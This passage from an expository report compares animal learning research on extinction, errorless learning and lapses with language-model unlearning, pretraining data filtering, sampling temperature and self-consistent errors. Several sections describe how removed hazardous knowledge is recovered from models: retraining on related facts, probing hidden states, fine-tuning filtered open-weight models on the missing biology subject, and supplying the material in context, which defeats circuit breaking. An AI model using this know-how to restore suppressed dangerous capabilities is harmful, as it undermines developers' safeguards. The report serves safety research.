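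Developers can also train the model to reply "I don't know" or to give wrong answers. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's *hidden states*, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, whenever the text concerns the forbidden subject. *K-Bench* (2026) contrasts all of these with methods that alter the model's input, internal activity or output while it runs, without changing its weights. These runtime methods preserve general ability but may leave the knowledge in place.

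### Removed or hidden

A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the information, or it may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference exactly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a developer trained a model on that fact and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning truly removes the date, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the random variation that training always produces. With $Y$ for the correct answer, $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after it, the condition is

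$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

$I$ is *mutual information*, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If it is zero, no method could recover the answer from the weights.

Nobody can directly calculate how much information remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a test. They chose facts that are practically impossible to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. The retraining could not teach the model the tested facts, so correct answers beyond the level of guessing had to come from information still in the weights.

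For knowledge from the model's original training, models unlearned with any of the three methods that Deeb and Roger tested recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Most of the information had therefore survived, though the figure somewhat overstates how much came back, because a model that guesses among four answers is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 70% after retraining, 88% of that would be 61.6%, or about 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

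Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep had dropped to 25%. Retraining still restored much of its accuracy on the forgotten dates.

They got a different result with invented birthdays, which they had taught the model in a short extra round of training. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but recovery with the other two methods was below 35%. Accuracy after retraining was therefore also below 35%, compared with up to 31.2% for a model that had never learned the birthdays, so those two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that information added late in training is relatively superficial and easy to remove, though they tested only one set of such facts. If they are right, researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts will overestimate how well it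 works on older knowledge.

Low recovery cannot prove that the information was removed, because the test might have failed to reach it. To check for this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and the test raised it to 83%. But the test might still fail against a method that hid every fact in a different part of the network.

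### Later tests of unlearning

Later studies mostly confirm that the knowledge survives, though some newer methods make it harder to recover. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sorted the results of unlearning by whether further training could reverse them and whether the model's other abilities suffered. In one model, one method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the strength of unlearning, and brief retraining returned it to about 77%. This retraining used the forget set itself, so some of the gain could have been fresh learning. Repeated or aggressive unlearning sometimes did permanent damage, but usually to the rest of the model as well as the target knowledge. Xu and colleagues found one case of seemingly irreversible forgetting that was confined to the target.

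Information missing from a model's answers can also remain in its internal activity. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested whether the hidden states of an unlearned model still distinguished the right answer from a wrong one. With two options, a model without the information would be right half the time. After a standard unlearning method, accuracy in some layers was about 20%. Being wrong that consistently requires information about which answer is right, just as a student who gets 20% on a long true-or-false test probably knows the material and is reversing the answers. A newer method in the same study brought accuracy to about 50%, the level expected if the information had been removed.

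Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned this kind of internal test into a score. They used a full model that knew the material, a comparison model that had never seen it, and the unlearned model. They replaced the full model's hidden states at one layer with those of another model and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer dropped. Let $\Delta_l^{\text{never}}$ be the drop at layer $l$ when the replacement comes from the comparison model, and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ the drop when it comes from the unlearned one. The score for a single fact is

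$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}} \cdot r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}}}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{never}}} \text{, limited to the range 0 to 1.}$$

The sum covers only layers where the comparison model causes a noticeable drop. Suppose the comparison model causes drops of 2 and 1 at two such layers, and the unlearned model causes drops of 0.5 and 1. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, and the score is $(2 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 1)/3 = 0.5$. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model disrupts the answer as much as a model that never had the knowledge.

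Lee, Kim and Jo checked their score on models trained without 10% or 50% of the material. The models scored 0.153 and 0.496, close to the true proportions. Given one model trained on the material and one that was not, the score ranks the two correctly about 97% of the time, compared with about 72% for a common measure of how closely a model's answers match the correct text.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why tests of a model's answers can fail. The last part of a language model, the decoder, converts hidden states into probabilities for the next token. Changing the decoder can make sensitive information almost invisible in the output without altering that information in the earlier layers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, defines true forgetting as behaving like a model trained from scratch without the forget set (the data to be forgotten),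 and describes it as an open challenge for large language models. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists relearning better than several older ones but still falls short of a model retrained without the data.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

How quickly a model relearns something is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly it would have learned the same thing for the first time. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small network on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only, to represent the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual network to reproduce the English-only network's outputs in both languages until the outputs nearly matched.

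A test based on those outputs would have shown perfect unlearning. But when Lee, Foote and colleagues trained both networks on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same pattern when they compared networks that had once learned multiplication and division with networks that had not.

A third network started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only network. It then learned Korean about as fast as the English-only network did. The third network and the formerly bilingual one had imitated the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean came from what their weights contained before that training.

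*Distillation* means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. In practice developers have no ideal model to copy, so the team distilled models that had been through ordinary unlearning. The new networks relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than the models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network trained only on filtered data. This is probably because unlearning can leave unused knowledge in the old weights, whereas a fresh network acquires only what it can learn from the outputs.

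How well a distilled model resists relearning still depends on the quality of the unlearned model it was distilled from. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left accuracy at 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the unwanted multiplication and division. RMU left accuracy at 62% on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, and the model distilled from it resisted relearning less.

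Training a fresh network is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old one only partly. If $\theta$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random numbers, the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network the researchers replace, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. They then train the damaged network to imitate the undamaged one. A larger $\alpha$ makes the repaired network relearn more slowly, but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the network resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation. The researchers needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data.

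The results were weaker for a larger model, with two billion weights, and for hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. The procedure slowed relearning but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they used too little text for the repair, only 0.015% of the size of the original training data, but they did not test this by using much more.

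### How far the parallel goes

A rat or a language model can stop giving a response on every test at the end of training and still retain the learning behind it. A rat that has lost its fear in context B can still show it in context A, and a model that fails a question in one form can answer it in another. More of the same treatment may not help. A hundred extinction trials prevented renewal no better than 20, and Deeb and Roger's strongest unlearning damaged the rest of the model before it removed the dates.

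The procedures are less alike, since extinction withholds the shock without directly opposing the fear, whereas unlearning trains the model to avoid particular answers or to give others. Unlearning is closer to *counterconditioning*, in which a tone that once signalled shock comes to signal food. The rat's fear gives way to a response to food, but Bouton reports that the fear returns if the rat is shocked again.

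Bouton's account, in which a rat has a second memory that depends on context, also applies to networks only by analogy. The tests of unlearning show that the original information survives, but not that the network has stored a competing memory that it retrieves in particular contexts. Spontaneous recovery has no equivalent in a stored network either, because the network's weights do not change while it is not in use.

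Slow relearning does not prove that the original learning is gone, in animals or in neural networks. Rats sometimes relearned a fear slowly even though the original learning had survived, and some unlearning methods are designed to make later training harder. Deeb and Roger tested one of these methods, RepNoise, and after a wider search for training settings they recovered as much accuracy as they could get by retraining the original model. The case for removal is stronger when a network starts with random weights and is trained by distillation, because it never contained the original memory. It can still learn the material from enough examples, as the English-only network did with Korean.

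## Errors that were never learned

Extinction and unlearning both begin with a learner that already makes the error, and both tend to leave some of the original learning intact. If a learner never picks up the error, there is no old learning to return. The psychologist Herbert Terrace came close to this with pigeons in the early 1960s. Some language model developers now try something similar by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

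### Terrace's red and green keys

To teach a pigeon to peck a red key but not a green one, an experimenter would normally show it both colours and give food only for pecks at red. The pigeon pecks both at first, then gradually stops pecking green because those pecks bring no food. Terrace (1963), in *Discrimination learning with and without "errors"*, showed that an animal can learn the difference without making such errors, which psychologists had thought were necessary.

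Terrace first taught his birds to peck the red key. Soon afterwards he introduced the other key in a form that was easy to ignore, dark and present for only five seconds. He then brightened it in 13 steps and gradually left it on for longer, until it was a fully lit green key that stayed on for three minutes. By the end, the keys differed only in colour, and the birds had learned to tell them apart with few or no pecks at green.

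He also varied when and how the green key appeared. Birds made errors if they had long practice with the red key before the green one appeared, or if green differed from red only in colour from the start. Avoiding errors therefore required introducing the green key both early and gradually.

Starting early probably helps because long practice with red makes a bird ready to peck any lit key, including a green one. The gradual change probably helps because a dark key gives the bird little reason to peck, and each step alters the key so slightly that the bird keeps treating it the same way.

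In a follow-up the same year, Terrace used the colours to teach a harder distinction, between a vertical and a horizontal line. He laid the vertical line over the red key and the horizontal line over the green one, then slowly faded out the colours. Birds could learn the lines this way without errors, but birds he switched abruptly from colours to lines made many.

### How many errors "errorless" allows

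Psychologists call this method *errorless learning*, though the term allows some errors. In *Errorless learning in newborn chicks*, Robinson, Foster and Bridges (1976) counted a bird as errorless if it pecked the unrewarded key no more than 40 times, and they cite Terrace and others for the same limit. A bird could meet that standard without eliminating the error in this report's sense.

Even this standard can be hard to reach. Robinson and colleagues note that when Karpicke and Hearst used a fading procedure with 61 pigeons in 1975, only nine learned the colours errorlessly.

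In one experiment, nine newly hatched chicks learned to peck a red key for food. After each portion of food, the key went dark for five seconds. For six of the chicks, the dark key was gradually turned green, becoming slightly brighter after every fifth portion. For the other three, it was bright green from the start. All six chicks in the first group completed five sessions in a row without pecking the fully lit green key. The other three made more than five times as many errors. Their errors declined over 13 sessions, but none of them seemed likely to complete five sessions without one.

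Five sessions contained about 100 presentations of the green key. By the 3/n rule, a run of that length without errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The true limit is higher, because Robinson and colleagues stopped training each chick as soon as it completed such a run, and a chick that still made occasional errors would eventually have completed such a run by luck. The contrast between the groups is more informative than the run. It also shows that the method works without a long history of errors elsewhere, since the chicks had only just hatched.

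### What the birds had learned

Terrace thought that the green key remained neutral for a bird that had learned without errors. On this view, the bird had learned to peck red but nothing in particular about green. A bird trained in the ordinary way would have learned to hold back from pecking green, which psychologists call *inhibition*.

An experimenter can test whether green inhibits pecking or is neutral by showing the bird a range of colours around green. If green inhibits pecking, the bird should peck least at green and more at colours further from it. Terrace found no such dip in his errorless birds, which seemed to support his view that green was neutral for them.

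Karpicke and Hearst disagreed. Terrace had given no food during this test, and his errorless birds had hardly pecked at any of the colours, so their pecking could not fall further at green. This is a *floor effect*, a limit on what a measurement can show, and is unrelated to an error floor. Karpicke and Hearst kept their birds pecking by giving food for some pecks during the test, and most of the errorless birds then pecked least at the colour that had gone unrewarded. Rilling, Caplan and colleagues (1975), in *Inhibitory stimulus control following errorless discrimination learning*, also studied inhibition in pigeons that had learned with few errors, with a green key rewarded and a line unrewarded.

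The test with food is more convincing because it could have shown either result. It suggests that a bird can learn, without ever pecking a key, that the key signals no food. Karpicke and Hearst concluded that the decisive factor is the negative relation between the key and food, which the bird experiences whether or not it pecks.

Terrace's errorless birds also flapped their wings and stamped their feet less than his ordinarily trained pigeons when the unrewarded key was lit, which he took as further evidence that they were different. But Rilling and Caplan later found aggression in pigeons trained with the errorless method too, so the unrewarded key can upset a bird that has made few errors.

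Avoiding an error from the start can also make it difficult to learn a new rule. Marsh and Johnson (1968), in *Discrimination reversal following learning without "errors"*, trained pigeons with Terrace's method and then swapped the keys, so that pecking the formerly unrewarded one now produced food. Most of the errorless birds did not peck it once in five days, so they never discovered the change. This fits either account of what they had learned, because a bird would leave the key alone whether it had no habit of pecking it or had learned to hold back.

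The effect does not always appear. In *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning*, three pigeons had Terrace's early, gradual training and three had late, abrupt training. After the swap, the two groups pecked the formerly unrewarded key at essentially the same rate, except for one bird from the gradual group that took much longer to start. Only two of the three birds in the gradual group had learned without errors.

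### Pet dogs and coloured circles

Dog trainers often recommend errorless learning, but Handley, Hazel and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing trial-and-error to errorless learning procedures in training pet dogs*, found no earlier study comparing it directly with trial and error in dogs. They taught dogs to touch either a blue or a yellow circle with their nose for a treat. Four dogs learned by trial and error. Four others began with five sessions of ten trials in which the wrong circle was absent at first, then appeared at 20% brightness and gradually brightened to full.

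Three of the four dogs in the errorless group learned the task, compared with only one in the trial-and-error group. Learning the task meant choosing correctly on at least eight of ten trials in three consecutive sessions. The errorless dogs also averaged 1.6 signs of frustration per session, such as whining or moving away, compared with 8.8 for the trial-and-error dogs.

Yet the dogs in the errorless group made many errors. Over the first eight sessions with both circles at full brightness, they chose wrongly on 41.6% of trials, compared with 36.0% for the trial-and-error group. The trial-and-error group's rate was lower because those dogs made no choice on 22.8% of trials, compared with 3.2% for the errorless group. When they did choose, the errorless dogs were wrong 43% of the time and the trial-and-error dogs 47%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

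The method therefore seems to have done more to keep the dogs willing to work than to prevent mistakes. Handley and colleagues suggest that they faded in the wrong circle too quickly, using five steps of brightness instead of Terrace's 13. The evidence is also thin, because only eight of the 24 dogs recruited reached the final stage and the statistical tests wrongly treated sessions with the same dog as independent.

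### Leaving material out of a model's training

A developer who wants a language model to lack some dangerous knowledge can remove the relevant documents before training. This goes further than Terrace's method, in which the pigeon eventually saw the green key at full brightness. The "error" here is an accurate answer that the developer doesn't want the model to give.

Prevention matters most for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that this training usually undoes existing safeguards within a few hundred steps. To see whether filtering would last longer, they trained several models from scratch, each of which had 6.9 billion weights and saw 550 billion tokens of text. As the target for filtering, they chose knowledge of biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless enough to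 publish in a test.

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their filter flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of them. The strictest version removed every flagged document. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but for the last 50 billion tokens it used a small classifier to keep flagged documents classified as safe. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

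The standard test of what the models knew has four options per question. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second version of the test, which never shows the model the options side by side and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each one. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, while their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall.

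Even a perfect filter would not make every correct answer impossible, since a model can still guess.

### Training the filtered models on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the subject they had filtered out. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of such text, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. By this measure, the protection from filtering lasted more than ten times as long as that from the best safeguards developers add after training.

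The comparison method was *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, unrelated to the subject, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. We would expect this result if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge but left it in the weights, while the filtered models had little of it to uncover.

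Circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge better than filtering did on the multiple-choice version of the test. An attack that altered the models' internal activity also raised the filtered models' scores on that version, but not on the version without visible options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack improved the models' guessing rather than their knowledge of biology.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This often made the filtered models score higher on questions about the subject, so leaving the subject out worked better than teaching wrong answers about it. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

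The filter's key terms came from the same collection of documents that the attacks later used, so it was well matched to the subject. It might lack this advantage elsewhere, and a subject with a less distinctive vocabulary would be harder to filter out.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Hacking is such a subject, because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from which it had tried to remove hacking ability. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking material had got into the text for *mid-training*, a phase between the first general training and the last adjustments. It had also got into the tasks for *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries things out and a program rewards success.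 Moonshot removed the material from both and kept general programming.

The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures to curb hacking. Its failure rate was therefore twice as high, at 19% rather than 9.5%, but it still succeeded about four times out of five and did better than its predecessor.

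This is a clear case of reduction, and Moonshot did not aim for more. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push hacking ability beyond what already existed. At least two things may explain why so much ability remained. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start of training, whereas the reports on Kimi mention no filtering of the general text used before mid-training. Second, a model that can read code closely and predict what it will do already has much of what it needs to find a flaw.

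### Working out or looking up what is missing

The second reason also applies to factual knowledge. A model that has never read a fact may be able to infer it from others. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately preserved general biology, and a capable enough model might use it to work out some of what they removed. Their experiment gives little evidence of how far this could go, because their models were small and they trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on the public version of the test. A stronger model would know more and reason better.

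A model can also read the missing material after training, in a document supplied by a user or on a web page it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. When they put the summary before the question, the filtered models answered well. The researchers suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own computers could give only trusted users access to a database of the sensitive material. But someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can supply the documents themselves.

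Circuit breaking helped here. Filtered models that had also undergone it mostly failed the questions even when given text that contained the answer. But no model, including those with both protections, withstood an attacker who first trained it on the subject and then gave it the text.

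## Errors on easy trials and deliberate randomness

A learner that has never picked up a wrong response can still make mistakes if its choices are partly random. Well-trained rats and mice choose wrongly on a fairly steady share of trials even when the evidence is plain. Psychologists call these errors *lapses*, and in rodent experiments they can reach 10–20% of all trials (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022, *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*).

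### Measuring lapses

In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (2021), Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues gave rats a one-second stream of clicks, flashes or both. The rat earned a drop of water at the port on its right if the stream had more than 12.5 events per second, and at the port on its left if it had fewer. Rates ran from 9 to 16 per second, so streams near 12.5 were hard to judge and those at either end were easy.

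If imperfect hearing and sight were a rat's only problem, it would often be wrong near 12.5 and almost never at the extremes. Instead, the rats' error rates levelled off above zero. The *psychometric function*, a curve that relates choices to the strength of the evidence, captures this with two lapse parameters:

$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

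Here $\psi(x)$ is the probability that the rat goes right when the rate is $x$, and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve (the cumulative normal distribution) that climbs from 0 to 1. The midpoint $\mu$ is the rat's boundary between "slow" and "fast". The less precisely the rat perceives the rate, the larger the spread $\sigma$ and the more gradually the curve climbs. The lapse parameter $\gamma$ is the chance the rat goes right even when the stream is unmistakably slow, and $\lambda$ is the chance it goes left even when the stream is unmistakably fast. With $\gamma = 0.08$ and $\lambda = 0.09$, a rat goes to the wrong port on 8% of unmistakably slow streams and 9% of unmistakably fast ones.

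Across 17 rats and 347,537 trials, the two lapse parameters added up to 0.21 on average for clicks, 0.17 for flashes and 0.06 when the two were presented together. For 15 of the 17 rats, a curve with lapses fitted better than one without, even by a statistical test that heavily penalises extra parameters.

### Inattention, slips and exploration

A rat might lapse because it missed the stream and had to guess. It might judge the stream correctly but slip and go to the wrong port. Or it might know the better port and deliberately try the other, in case the rewards are not what it thinks. Choosing an option to learn about it, at the risk of losing a reward, is called *exploration*.

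Slips should be equally common whatever the rat has heard or seen, so they cannot explain why rats lapsed so rarely when clicks and flashes came together. Inattention could explain it, because two streams are harder to miss than one. To test this, Pisupati and colleagues added trials on which the clicks varied as usual but the flashes always came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to help. These trials were as noticeable as the other combined trials, yet the rats lapsed more on them. That counts against inattention, though only five rats took part and the predicted pattern held for four of them.

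The researchers then changed the reward at one port. For three rats, a correct choice on the right earned 36 microlitres of water instead of 24, while the left port still gave 24. Lapses on fast streams became rarer, and lapses on slow streams did not change. For another three rats, the right port gave only 16 microlitres. Their lapses on fast streams became more common, again with no change on slow ones.

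Neither inattention nor slips would produce this pattern. A rat that had missed the stream would favour the better-paying port whichever stream was playing, so both kinds of lapse would change. Slips would not depend on the reward at all. Exploration fits if the rat chooses by the *softmax* rule,

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (Q_R - Q_L)}},$$

where $Q_R$ and $Q_L$ are the amounts of water the rat expects on each side, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours the larger. On an unmistakably fast stream, the rat expects the full right-hand reward $r_R$ on one side and nothing on the other. The chance of going left is then

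$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta r_R}}, \qquad \text{and likewise} \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta r_L}}.$$

Suppose $\beta r$ is 2.4 for the ordinary drop, which makes both lapse rates 8.3%. If the right-hand drop becomes 1.5 times as large, $\lambda$ falls to 2.7%, and if it shrinks to two-thirds of its ordinary size, $\lambda$ rises to 16.8%. In both cases $\gamma$ stays at 8.3% because it depends only on the left-hand reward.

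On 6% of trials, a light simply showed the rat which port held water. The rats then went to the wrong port about 0.3% of the time when the water was on the left and 1.1% when it was on the right, so slips can account for only a small part of the lapses. (A light at the port also attracts attention, so these trials say less about inattention.)

Under this account, the lapse rate can fall with training. As a rat becomes surer of how much reward each port gives, $\beta$ rises and the rat explores less, and Pisupati and colleagues did see lapses fall with training. But a rat that believes the rewards might change can never be completely sure of them, and the model predicts that it will keep exploring even after long training.

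### Errors that come in runs

Ashwood and colleagues found that lapses cluster together, whereas standard explanations treat each one as a separate event, like a coin toss. They analysed data from 37 mice that had learned to turn a wheel to show which side of a screen held a striped pattern. In their statistical model, a mouse is always in one of several hidden states, each with its own way of choosing, and may stay or switch after every trial.

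Three states described the mice well. In the "engaged" state, a mouse relied on the pattern. In the other two, it mostly favoured the left or the right. One mouse was correct on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% when engaged and only 60% and 58% in the two biased states. A typical engaged spell lasted 24 trials, and a typical biased spell 12 or 13. If lapses were independent and occurred on 20% of trials, runs of them would average only 1.25 trials.

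Given these results, one-sided errors do not by themselves show that an animal is exploring, since a mouse that favours the left for a dozen trials will make errors mainly when the right is correct. Pisupati's reward changes are better evidence of exploration, because a general shift towards the more rewarding port should also have produced more errors on the other side. Ashwood and colleagues leave open whether their states reflect exploration or an incompletely learned task. Fullness may also contribute to errors. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow, 2025) found that mice were more likely to become disengaged after earning more rewards.

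Some errors that look like random lapses depend on earlier trials. In *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (2024), Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues studied 152 rats that heard clicks on both sides and had to choose the side with more. In their model, a rat starts each trial already leaning towards one side because of earlier choices and rewards, and the new clicks must overcome that lean. Averaged over many trials, the resulting errors look like lapses, but the rat's recent history partly predicts them. About 17% of the rats' lapses varied with the previous trial. In *Prediction of Choice from Competing Mechanosensory and Choice-Memory Cues* (2019), Campagner, Evans and colleagues found something similar in mice that located a pole with a single whisker. When a mouse was wrong, its previous choice predicted what it did, but the bending of its whisker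 did not.

### What lapses may be good for

If lapses come from exploration, an animal that lapses more should notice a changed rule sooner. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two macaques. On each trial a monkey chose among three pictures that differed in colour and shape, and earned a reward for choosing the one with a particular feature, such as "blue" or "triangle". After 15 correct choices the rewarded feature changed without warning.

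In sessions where the monkeys lapsed more just before a rule change, they made fewer perseverative errors (sticking to the old rule) after it. The correlation was −0.52 over 89 sessions, but it was clear in only one of the two monkeys.

The timing of errors within a session also suggests more than one cause. Errors became more common as a session went on, as they would if the monkeys were getting tired or bored, but the proportion that were lapse-like fell. Ebitz and colleagues argue that exploration was declining, since there is less to gain from learning near the end of a session. But a falling proportion does not establish that lapses became rarer. For example, if errors rose from 15% of choices to 20% while the lapse-like share of errors fell from 40% to 35%, lapses would still rise from 6% of choices to 7%.

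Both monkeys later gave themselves cocaine for several weeks, in sessions separate from the tests. Lapses before rule changes then fell by 7.1 percentage points in one monkey and 4.0 in the other. Overall accuracy improved, but more of the remaining errors came from sticking to an old rule. Similarly, most of the pigeons that had learned without errors never pecked the key that had begun to produce food.

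### Programs that choose at random

Designers build the same trade-off into learning programs. Under a common rule called *ε-greedy*, a program usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but with a small probability $e$ it picks at random among all $k$ actions. A random pick is wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$, so even a program that has correctly identified the best action makes errors at a rate of

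$$e \times \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

With four actions and $e = 0.1$, the error rate is 7.5%. More experience does not lower it, because the remaining errors are not caused by gaps in what the program has learned.

The designer can reduce $e$ over time, but whether the errors ever end depends on how fast it falls. Suppose a program chooses between two actions and already rates the right one higher. If $e$ is $1/t$ at step $t$, the program makes about seven random errors on average in the first million steps. The error rate tends to zero, but the errors never stop, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit. If $e$ is $1/t^2$, the program makes less than one random error on average, however long it runs. But it also makes fewer than two random picks on average, far too few to correct a mistaken rating.

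A simpler solution is to let the program explore during training and set $e$ to zero when it goes into use. This eliminates the random errors, but if the program wrongly rates an action as best, it will make that mistake every time.

### One slip in a million tokens

The random draw of tokens is a similar source of error in language models. If $z_i$ is the network's score for token $i$, the probability of that token is

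$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

This is the softmax rule again, with many options instead of two ports. The number $T$, called the *temperature*, has the opposite effect to $\beta$, so a higher temperature makes the choice more random.

Suppose that one token in a million is a slip, whatever came before it. The probability of at least one slip in a million tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%,$$

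where $e$ is now the constant 2.718. If further training makes slips ten times rarer, the figure falls to about 9.5%. How much damage a slip does in a long task depends on whether the model or something else corrects it.

### Lowering the temperature and cutting off unlikely tokens

Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Whether this helps depends on which token is right. In the table, the model chooses between two tokens. The wrong token starts with a probability of 1% in one case and 60% in the other.

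| Setting | Chance of error if the wrong token starts at 1% | Chance of error if the wrong token starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 1% | 60% |
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.01% | 69% |
| $T = 0.25$ | 0.000001% | 84% |
| Always take the top token | 0 | 100% |

A low temperature almost removes the unlikely error, and always taking the top token removes it completely. The same settings make the likely error more frequent. At $T = 1$ the model would have given the right token 40% of the time, but it never does when the program always takes the top token.

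*Truncation* discards unlikely tokens before the draw. In *top-k* sampling, the program keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, perhaps 50. In *top-p* sampling, it keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 95%. Both methods give every discarded token a probability of exactly zero, which a low temperature alone cannot do.

The cutoff depends on a token's probability, though, not on whether the token is correct. (*Constrained decoding* instead blocks tokens that would break a formal rule.) If the correct token has a probability of 99%, a top-p limit of 95% leaves only that token. If the correct token has 90% and a wrong one has 6%, both remain, and the chance of an error after rescaling is 6.25%. The cutoff may also remove a correct token if the model gives it very little probability.

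### Errors the model prefers

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that remain when a model always picks its most likely token. They asked nine open-weight models, with 1 to 72 billion weights, science and general-knowledge questions. Whenever the answer produced this way was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 had the same meaning as the first, they called the error *self-consistent*.

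Larger models made markedly fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Both kinds of error began as the model's top choice, so neither was the result of an unlucky draw. However, by the calculation behind the 3/n rule, a model that gives fifteen matching answers could still give a different answer up to 18% of the time.

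Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, also separated consistent errors from random ones. They divided a model's error into *bias*, which measures how far its typical answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which measures how much its answers scatter:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

As models in one family grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or rose, though the rise was noisy. Total error fell in both cases. Tan's results resemble those for easy questions, where a larger model's remaining errors are mostly ones it repeats. Randomness remains a larger part of the error on hard tasks, and Hägele and colleagues found that its share also grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

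Combining several answers to the same question reduces the random part of the error. Suppose there are two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over 101 independent samples will be wrong about 2% of the time. But if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the vote will be wrong about 98% of the time. Like a lower temperature, voting makes the more likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right.

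Comparing a model's answers with one another also fails to reveal errors that the model repeats. Tan and colleagues measured how often a detector rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing would score 50%. For one model's answers to science questions, a method based on disagreement between samples scored 88% on errors that varied and 46% on errors that the model repeated.

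A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models seldom share them. When one model made a self-consistent error on a question, another consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A detector that used the first model's internal activity scored 79% on that model's self-consistent errors, and adding the second model's activity raised this to 87%. Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes these errors, but they suggest misconceptions common in the training data, or biases acquired in later training.

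## Errors fixed by a network's design or by what it learned first

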